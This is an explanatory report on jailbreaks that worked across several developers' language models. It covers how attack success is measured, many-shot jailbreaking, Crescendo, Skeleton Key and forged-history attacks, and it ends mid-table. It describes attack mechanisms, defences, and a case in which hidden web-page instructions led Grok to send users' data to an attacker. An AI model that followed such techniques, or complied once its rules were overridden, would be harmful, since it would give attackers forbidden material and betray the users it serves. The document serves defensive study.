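# Publicly disclosed jailbreaks that worked across many vendors' models

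## What does it mean for a jailbreak to work across vendors?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. Some jailbreaks depend on the quirks of a single model, but others, called cross-vendor jailbreaks, have worked on models from several competing developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

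These companies train their models separately, so an organisation worried about one model's weaknesses might hope to be safer using two or three. A cross-vendor jailbreak could work on all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. How serious the threat is depends on what the published tests measured, and interpreting those tests requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse requests.

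### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions. Its refusals come mostly from safety training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. One common method is reinforcement learning, which *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop in which the model produces answers, a grading function scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Instruction training and safety training work against each other. Learning to follow instructions can make a model more likely to comply with malicious requests, while safety training often makes it too cautious about harmless ones.

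In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) directs them to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and an unusual enough request can fall outside what the training covered.

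Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. A system message contains instructions from the developer or deployer, and the model should rank it above anything the user writes. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a system message forbids revealing a PIN, so the model should refuse when the user asks for it. OpenAI's full order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user and tool, where "tool" means material such as search results.

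Formally, the rule starts with the set of all possible responses and applies the instructions in order of rank. Each instruction removes the responses it doesn't allow, unless that would leave none, in which case the instruction is ignored. For example, a user's request for a reply in French narrows the set to French replies without the PIN. A request for the PIN itself would leave no responses, so it is ignored.

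Real models follow this ranking imperfectly. A model receives all the messages together in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and relies on markers and training to tell them apart. When human testers adapted their attacks to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, it followed the ranking 63.8% of the time. After Guo and colleagues trained it specifically on conflicts between messages, the figure was 88.2%.

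Companies that sell access to a model usually add defences around it, such as classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the answer as the model writes it. Their successor system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each part of the output together with the surrounding conversation, because pieces that look harmless alone can add up to something harmful. For Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 model, Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards. A person using a chatbot therefore interacts with the model, its system message and several other defences at once.

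### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the hostile instructions are in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, and the user is often the victim. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, hid instructions in a web page. When a user asked the chatbot Grok to summarise the page, Grok followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's personal data to the attacker.

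Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, however, treats jailbreaks and "direct prompt injection attacks" as the same thing. The overlap makes some sense because, as *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out, both can be failures of the instruction ranking. Readers comparing reports still have to check which attack the writer meant, because a defence against hidden instructions in web pages may do nothing about a user who types a forbidden request.

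### Universal and transferable

Two other words are easier to confuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests on a given model. A transferable jailbreak works, unchanged or nearly so, on models other than the one its author developed it on. Suppose a tester tries one jailbreak with four forbidden requests on three models, with these invented results:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Success rate by model |
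|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | complied | complied | complied | complied | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Model B | complied | refused | refused | refused | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Model C | complied | refused | complied | refused | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Success rate by request | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The jailbreak is universal on Model A, at least for these four requests, but not on Model B, where three of the four fail. It transfers to all three models for Request 1. An attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests, or of attempts, for which a model complies, and it is hard to interpret unless the writer specifies which share. The tester could say the method "works on all three models" or report a success rate of 100%, 58% or 25%, and each would be true of some part of the table.

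Definitions of "universal" vary in strictness. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* asked for methods that consistently get past the company's safety measures across many topics. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four developers' models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires a 75% success rate on the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. If the four invented requests made up such a field, the jailbreak would count as universal only against Model A.

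Real results can be patchier than the invented ones. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorized payments, replaying every attack on 14 models. Excluding a level where the prompt itself told the model to comply, there were 2,809 attacks. Of these, 83 succeeded against at least one model, 43 of those succeeded against exactly one, and none succeeded against more than five.

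How broadly a jailbreak works on a single model has already mattered to governments. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic argued that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones.

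### What to ask of a claim about "all major models"

Claims that a jailbreak works across vendors are not rare. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) presented Policy Puppetry, a method from the security company HiddenLayer, as both universal and transferable. How much such a claim establishes depends on what the testers attacked, how they judged the answers, and whether they changed the prompt between models.

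Testers may have attacked a bare model or a full product. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without added defences, while a request typed into a consumer chatbot passes through all the defences the company has added. Access through a programming interface falls between the two, since developers can add defences there too and, as Timm and colleagues note, usually do. Reports often mix these cases. McCauley and colleagues, for example, list 20 models and one product, Microsoft's Copilot, in the same table. Microsoft marked each model it tested as "base" or "hosted". It found that GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key unless the attack arrived in a system message, which most software built on GPT-4 does not let users write.

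A jailbreak can defeat a model's safety training and still fail against the product built on that model. Shortly after Fable 5 was released, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that getting a model past its own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers, and that these provide the strongest protection against the worst misuse. The company also said that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5. The product sends requests in sensitive fields to an older model, so a tester may not know which model has answered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in defining a jailbreak more narrowly, but the distinction between model and product is sound.

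The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, which two open-weight Llama models had produced under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model as more than twice as vulnerable as the newer one, and another found the reverse, while the human labels showed almost no difference. Part of the problem was simple error. For example, one judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

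A judge whose mistakes vary by model is the worst case for comparing vendors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and "failure" on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Timm and colleagues guarded against this by checking their automated judge against 600 human-labelled attempts. It wrongly reported success for 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so their counts are more likely too low than too high. McCauley and colleagues report only a "Yes" for each entry, without success rates, and do not explain who judged the answers.

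Like the judging method, the number of tries affects the measured success rate. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published study had compared the best of 392 responses for its own method with a single response for a rival. They also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

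Finally, a jailbreak may have used identical text on every model or text adapted to each one. Three of the 21 entries in McCauley and colleagues' table read "Yes (with minor adjustments)". CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from a US clearing house for software flaws, is inconsistent on this point. Its overview describes the attacks as working with "almost the exact same syntax", but its description omits "almost". Small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the difference between the success rate of an attack's best variant and the average across its variants, divided by the best rate. If three wordings succeed on 80%, 20% and 20% of requests, the average is 40% and the measure is 0.5, meaning that half of the 80% came from picking the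 right wording. An attacker who can try all three may succeed on more than 80% of requests, since different wordings can work on different requests.

### Prompt, technique and weakness

Because a method can still work after its wording changes, "the jailbreak" may refer to the exact prompt, the technique, or the underlying weakness. The exact prompt is a fixed text. The technique is the general method behind that text, which anyone can use to write a new prompt. The underlying weakness is the property of models that the technique exploits. In Policy Puppetry, the prompt is the wording that HiddenLayer published, and the technique is to disguise a request as a policy file. According to McCauley and colleagues, the weakness lies in how developers train models on instructions and policy-like text.

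A developer can quickly block a published prompt without stopping the technique behind it. Even a classifier that recognises the technique leaves the underlying weakness open to other routes. An old prompt failing in a retest is therefore weak evidence that anyone has repaired the weakness. Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to do poorly if copied word for word, because companies patch the widely circulated ones, so they rebuilt most of the published methods in new wording for their tests.

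### The main cases

- July 2023: Zou and colleagues publish *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, on computer-optimised text.
- April 2024: Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits long context windows.
- April 2024: Microsoft researchers describe Crescendo, which approaches a forbidden request indirectly.
- June 2024: Microsoft publishes Skeleton Key, after tests on seven models from six developers.
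- March 2025: Microsoft describes the Context Compliance Attack, which relies on a forged conversation history.
- 24 April 2025: HiddenLayer publishes Policy Puppetry, with results for eight developers.
- 25 April 2025: The CERT Coordination Center reports two jailbreaks, one affecting eight services and the other seven.
- July 2026: Cisco finds no major chatbot fully resistant to questions about biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88%, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*.
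- August 2026: FAR.AI reports universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

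## How does many-shot jailbreaking work, and on which models did it succeed?

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a single prompt with made-up exchanges in which an AI assistant answers questions it ought to refuse, then ends with the attacker's real question. After a handful of these exchanges, a safety-trained model usually still refuses, but after hundreds it often complies. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the method worked on models from four developers. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which briefed other AI companies before the paper's publication in April 2024. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

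Researchers had already studied short versions of the attack, and the long version became possible as context windows grew. According to Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

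### How demonstrations outweigh safety training

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word without being told to, and its parameters don't change. More examples usually improve the results, and many applications depend on this.

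The same ability works against safety training when the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests. Safety training makes refusal the likely response at the start of a conversation, but each demonstration is evidence that the assistant in this particular text behaves differently. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out what would happen if a model weighed such evidence by the rules of probability. In the simplest case the assistant is either one that complies or one that refuses, and the odds that it complies, after n demonstrations, are

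starting odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times more probable each demonstration is if the assistant complies than if it refuses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting odds are one to a million and r is 1.1. The attacker then needs about 145 demonstrations to make the odds even. If further safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to one to a billion, the attacker needs about 217 demonstrations, only 72 more.

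Arora and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this formula to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after its instruction and safety training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from demonstrations. In much smaller models they built for the study, heavier training could suppress an unwanted behaviour more thoroughly, but larger models needed more of it.

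### What the researchers tested

Anil and colleagues did most of their work on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. They used three kinds of question: requests for help with something harmful, yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions for which the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult.

For the harmful requests, they published success rates in four categories. Each figure is the share of questions that Claude 2.0 answered instead of refusing:

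| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The paper's table stops at 205 demonstrations, although the team tested up to 256. In a caption, the team describes the attack as working "consistently" at 256. That seems too strong for violent or hateful requests, most of which Claude 2.0 still refused at 205. However, the success rates were still rising at that point, with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to obtain, with a success rate above 50% after about eight demonstrations and above 90% after 256.

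The researchers used Claude 2.0 itself as the judge, prompting it with about a dozen labelled answers. Its labels matched human labels on 98% of 2,000 test cases, so simple misjudgement is unlikely to explain the trend. But it only separated refusals from potentially harmful answers, so an answer could count as a success without containing working instructions.

Another part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code, GPT-4 as the judge, and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best earlier method in HarmBench's published results had a 2% success rate on the same model. Combining many-shot prompting with other jailbreaks raised the figure to around 40%.

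An attacker who wants dangerous information may be unable to write demonstrations that contain it, so the researchers also tried demonstrations on other subjects. Demonstrations on a mix of other topics still got Claude 2.0 to answer questions about deception, but demonstrations about discrimination alone did not. In most categories, using mismatched demonstrations weakened the attack, though it still improved as the prompt grew. The researchers suggested that a long and varied enough prompt might be a universal jailbreak, but they did not demonstrate one.

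### The evidence from other developers' models

The comparison across developers used only the yes/no personality questions. It covered Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral's Mistral 7B. With around 128 demonstrations, each model gave the answer associated with psychopathy almost every time. The researchers left out Google's models because they did not provide the probabilities the analysis required.

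One method worked on five models from four companies, which is good evidence that the technique transferred. It is weaker evidence that the technique transferred for dangerous requests, because agreeing with a callous statement is a much milder failure than explaining how to build a weapon. The success rates in the table above are for Claude 2.0 alone.

The plain version of the attack also needed API access, which a software developer with an account had. ChatGPT and Claude.ai, the companies' consumer chat products, did not let users insert an invented conversation history, so ordinary users would have had to modify the method.

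### The power law

Success rates reveal little while a model almost always refuses. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test of a few hundred questions will probably show zero both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. As they added demonstrations, the results followed a formula known as a power law:

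NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

- NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer, averaged over many questions. A lower value means a more likely answer, and the unit is the nat.
- n is the number of demonstrations.
- C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the beginning. With one demonstration, the NLL is C + K.
- α sets how quickly further demonstrations reduce the NLL.
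- K is the level that the NLL approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the probability of the harmful answer approaches 1.

When K is zero, the formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's height, or intercept, and α determines its steepness.

A toy case with invented values shows why the difference between C and α matters. Let α be 0.5 and K be zero, so that the NLL is C divided by the square root of n. If C is 4, then 64 demonstrations give 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 nats, which is a probability of about 0.61. If a defence doubles C to 8, the same probability takes 256 demonstrations. The last two rows of this table change α instead:

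| C | α | Demonstrations needed for a probability of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 16 |

A defence that only raises C delays the attack but does not stop it if the context window is long enough. Doubling C cuts the probability of a harmful answer after a single demonstration from 1.8% to 0.03%, which would look like a great success in a short test, but the attacker can undo the improvement by making the prompt four times as long. A million-token window can hold about 14 times as much text as the longest prompts in the study. Lowering α is far more effective, and at an α of zero, extra demonstrations would have no effect.

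The formula describes a trend and does not directly predict success rates, because the NLL measures how likely one exact answer is, and a model can comply in many other words. This hardly matters for yes/no questions, but for full-length answers the measured values reached hundreds of nats, because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to safety. They also derived a power law from a simplified model of how a language model might combine information from its prompt. It treats each demonstration as a noisy signal about the pattern, so averaging n signals leaves an error proportional to 1/n. Neither result proves that jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, but if they do, developers may struggle to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning.

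Changing the format of the invented dialogue altered C but hardly affected α. An attacker can therefore evade a filter that looks for the usual format by using another one and still succeed with a long enough prompt. In this experiment, the unusual formats made the attack somewhat more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered them.

### Why larger models did worse

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer demonstrations to jailbreak. Their α was higher, meaning that they learned faster from the prompt. In the toy case, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the number of demonstrations from 64 to 16.

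Many-shot jailbreaking tended to work better on larger models, which Anthropic attributed to their generally better in-context learning. The company found this particularly worrying because larger models are also potentially the most harmful. But the comparison covers one company's models, which the paper identifies only by labels from "tiny" to "huge". It does not establish that a large model from one developer is easier to attack than a small model from another, since their safety training may differ.

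### Training and warnings as defences

Ordinary safety training had the weakness shown in the toy case. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during a model's supervised training, in which it imitates good answers, and during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised C without lowering α.

The researchers then trained models on the attack. In supervised training, a model learned to give harmless answers after up to ten demonstrations of bad behaviour, and the researchers tested it with up to 30. C rose again, while α stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result in a smaller model. The researchers concluded that none of this training gave lasting protection. That conclusion is partly an extrapolation, because for supervised training they inferred the effect of more than 30 demonstrations from the slope.

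The researchers acknowledged that a high enough C could still protect a product with a short context window, but they doubted this protection would hold because attackers can combine methods. In the toy case, a second jailbreak that halved C would cut the number of demonstrations needed from 256 back to 64.

Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In one test with 205 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against an undefended Claude 2.0. Adding examples of proper refusals to the start of the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. Anthropic's post lists the 2% result under classifying and modifying prompts, but in the paper, that result came from the warning alone, without a classifier.

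The 2% figure is impressive but comes from a narrow test. The paper's main text gives it for deceptive requests, whereas the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The researchers left the warning's effect on ordinary use for later work, and a model that reads a warning with every message might refuse harmless requests more often. They also reported no test against an attacker who had adapted to the warning.

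### Later attempts to fix the weakness

A few months later, Meta tried to counter the attack by training its Llama 3 models on safe answers that follow unsafe demonstrations, as described in its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta reported that this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 demonstrations and had little or no effect on refusals of harmless requests. The tests were internal, and Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers.

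Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, provided more detail. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them attacks that ended in a proper refusal and others entirely harmless. Then they attacked it with as many demonstrations as would reliably fit, which was 48 in most tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two automated judges, rated these shares of the answers as inappropriate:

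| Test set | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 4% |
| Insults | 96% | 0% |

Retraining also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to their training data, which included attacks with altered speaker labels as well as standard ones. Their training prompts were also longer, with up to 65 demonstrations instead of ten. Either difference might explain why their model learned to resist the pattern in general.

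They tested a second defence, in which the company hosting the model strips out the special markers that separate one speaker's text from another's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Even without retraining, this stopped almost all the attacks that used harmful questions, but the same judge still rated 73% of the answers in the insult test inappropriate. The researchers suspect that their small model could not make sense of the substitute markers, in which case the defence would be weaker on a larger one. The defence also requires control of the hosting, so it cannot protect an open-weight model that someone runs at home. Retraining can protect such a model, although anyone with the parameters can train the protection away.

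After retraining, the model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn an ordinary task from examples. In long everyday conversations, however, automated judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one.

The main uncertainty is what happens in longer prompts. On the first set of harmful questions, the slope was flatter but not zero, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would reappear at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because, by their account, the model's context window was 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, four times the estimated length.

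Kim and colleagues also questioned whether the attack depends on harmful demonstrations. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, on 50 clearly harmful requests. Success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations. In the clearest cases, it peaked early, fell, and rose again as the prompt approached the maximum length. The prompt's length mattered more than its content. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and so did meaningless text. Varying the topics did not consistently help, contrary to what the original study found.

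Training against harmful demonstrations could miss this kind of weakness. When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training, the trained version resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta's fix may therefore have worked on the attack it targeted without stopping a related one. Most of the prompts in these experiments also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The results therefore mainly show the effect of long prompts combined with another jailbreak.

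A series of harmful demonstrations may now make some models more likely to refuse. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025), a study of a different jailbreak, found that an attack based on demonstrations sometimes did worse on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini than no attack at all. The researchers suspect that too many harmful examples trigger the model's safety training.

All these follow-up results are for models released in 2024. The evidence for 2026 models is less direct. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, but a model could stay below their 75% threshold even if each additional demonstration still made it slightly more likely to comply.

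## What did Microsoft find with Skeleton Key and its related attacks?

Between April 2024 and March 2025, Microsoft published three attacks that worked on several developers' models and needed far less text than many-shot jailbreaking, which requires very long prompts. Crescendo leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. Skeleton Key gets it to change its own rules of conduct, and the Context Compliance Attack gives it a false record of its earlier replies.

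### Crescendo and gradual escalation

In Crescendo, the user starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each building on the model's last answer. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, attribute the attack's success to models' tendency to follow patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Microsoft found that filters examining one message at a time missed the attack, because no single message needs to look harmful.

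The researchers measured the effect in Llama 2 70B, an open-weight Meta model, with a mild test in which a three-message conversation ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". That probability was 99.9% after the full conversation and 17.3% without the first message. It fell below 1% when the last message named the word instead of referring back to the model's earlier answer.

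The main manual test covered ten tasks, ranging from a methamphetamine recipe to an article against vaccines, with up to four attempts at each. The targets included GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Gemini Ultra, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2 70B. The paper's table shows only one failure, on the methamphetamine recipe with Gemini Ultra. In two other cases, Gemini Pro produced the forbidden text but a filter in Google's product caught it. The paper's introduction calls Claude 2 "totally resistant" to writing a sex scene, but the table marks that task as a success for the attack.

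The researchers also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages. They ran it ten times on each request, with up to ten turns per run, and compared it with many-shot jailbreaking on requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Target and requests | Crescendo: attempts that succeeded | Crescendo: requests with any success | Many-shot: attempts that succeeded | Many-shot: requests with any success |
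|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 from AdvBench | 56.2% | 98% | 37.0% | 86% |
| Gemini Pro, 50 from AdvBench | 82.6% | 100% | 35.4% | 88% |
| GPT-4, 100 from HarmBench | 63.2% | 91% | 38.9% | 70% |

The 98% figure for GPT-4 assumes the attacker can try ten times. An average attempt succeeded only a little more than half the time. GPT-4 also judged the results, followed by a second GPT-4 review to correct mistakes and a manual check of the highest-scoring results. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking may favor Crescendo because the researchers had no access to the original demonstrations. They used substitutes from another dataset, and only 100 of them against GPT-4.

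The automated attack succeeded at least 20% of the time on each of a smaller set of 12 severe requests. These tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B. Results were similar for the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, whereas many-shot jailbreaking had tended to work better on larger models.

To test whether exact prompts transferred, the researchers replayed questions that had worked on other models, unchanged, on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The success rate was at least 90% for a piece of election misinformation but close to zero for an extremist manifesto and an explicit sex scene. Some of the questions referred to answers the new model had never given, so these figures are a lower bound. Even so, attacks written for the target model did better, so the technique transferred between vendors more reliably than any fixed set of questions.

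A later Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and these were more than 99% accurate on ordinary single questions. They then applied the classifiers to the final, harmful answers from five Crescendo conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation they gave the model. The classifiers usually labelled fewer of the same words harmful when the model had more of the conversation. Each turn seems to have kept the model's internal activity in the range associated with harmless text, so nothing triggered a refusal.

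The pattern also appeared in a version of the model that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. In its developers' tests, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against this version 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the two figures come from different tests and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge's verdicts sometimes didn't match their own definition of success.

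### Skeleton Key and the model's own rules

In Skeleton Key, the attacker asks the model to change its rules of conduct so that it answers every request, adding a warning to harmful material instead of refusing. The attack relies on the model accepting this change from someone with no authority to make it. Once it does, the attacker can ask for forbidden material openly, without Crescendo's gradual approach.

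Microsoft published its findings on 26 June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. In tests during April and May, Microsoft found that the attack worked on seven models:

- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- OpenAI's GPT-4o
- Mistral's Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R Plus

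The requests covered explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft reported that all seven models complied fully, adding only the warning. It told the affected developers before publication.

### Why GPT-4 resisted

GPT-4, which is not among the seven, resisted the attack when it came from the user but not when it came in the system message. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 was distinguishing system messages from user input. That explanation fits the pattern because Skeleton Key is a request to change the model's rules, which a model that ranks instructions by source should reject from a user but may accept from the deployer.

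Many models of the time did not make this distinction well. In the OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that models often gave system messages and user text the same priority. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with the full privileges of the operating system. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages priority over user text, its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

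However, Wallace and colleagues placed the attacks in the system message in the jailbreak tests, so a preference for system messages over user messages cannot explain that gain. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse jailbreak text wherever it appeared. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

GPT-4's resistance probably did not come from the new ranking method. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), describes that model as the first to use the method, and Microsoft had finished its tests by then. Microsoft also did not explain why GPT-4 resisted the attack when GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, did not. Its explanation for GPT-4 is plausible, but it reported no experiment that would rule out others.

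Ranking the system message above the user's messages protects a product only if attackers cannot write the system message. Anyone with direct API access to GPT-4 could write one. OpenAI now ranks outside developers below the system message, so in principle API customers no longer have the position that Skeleton Key needed.

That boundary has been hard to strengthen in practice. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that extra training helped GPT-5-Mini with conflicts between system and user messages, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86 out of 1.

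### How much the Skeleton Key results establish

Microsoft says the models "complied fully", but its post doesn't give success rates or the number of requests and attempts. Readers can't tell whether Skeleton Key worked every time or whether Microsoft counted a request as a success after several failures. Microsoft also doesn't explain who judged the answers, which can affect the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that replacing keyword matching with an AI judge cut the average success rate of attacks in less common languages from 96.0% to 2.7%.

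The post also doesn't systematically compare the results with the same requests sent without the attack, although one screenshot shows a model refusing before the attack and complying after it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for other jailbreaks on eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one, so the second number alone would greatly exaggerate the jailbreaks' effect. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. For Skeleton Key, the missing baseline matters most in categories such as political content and violence, where a model might answer some requests without the attack.

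Microsoft's results are still good evidence that one technique could defeat the safety training of models from six developers, on very different subjects. They don't show how reliably it did so, which developer's model was weakest, or whether the answers about weapons were accurate enough to use. The finding is more credible because Microsoft reported the GPT-4 exception, which weakened its main claim, and added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its public testing toolkit, so that others could try the attack.

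### The Context Compliance Attack and forged histories

The third attack depends on how services store conversations. A language model keeps no record of earlier requests, so it must receive the previous messages again each time. Many services leave the storage to the customer's software, which sends the whole history with each new message. This saves the provider money and makes the service easier to scale, but the provider often accepts the history without checking it. An attacker can therefore insert a fake reply in which the model offers the forbidden material. The model then tends to continue as if it had made the offer.

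Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tried this on 11 tasks with five attempts at each. They counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked all the answers by hand. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Successful tasks out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
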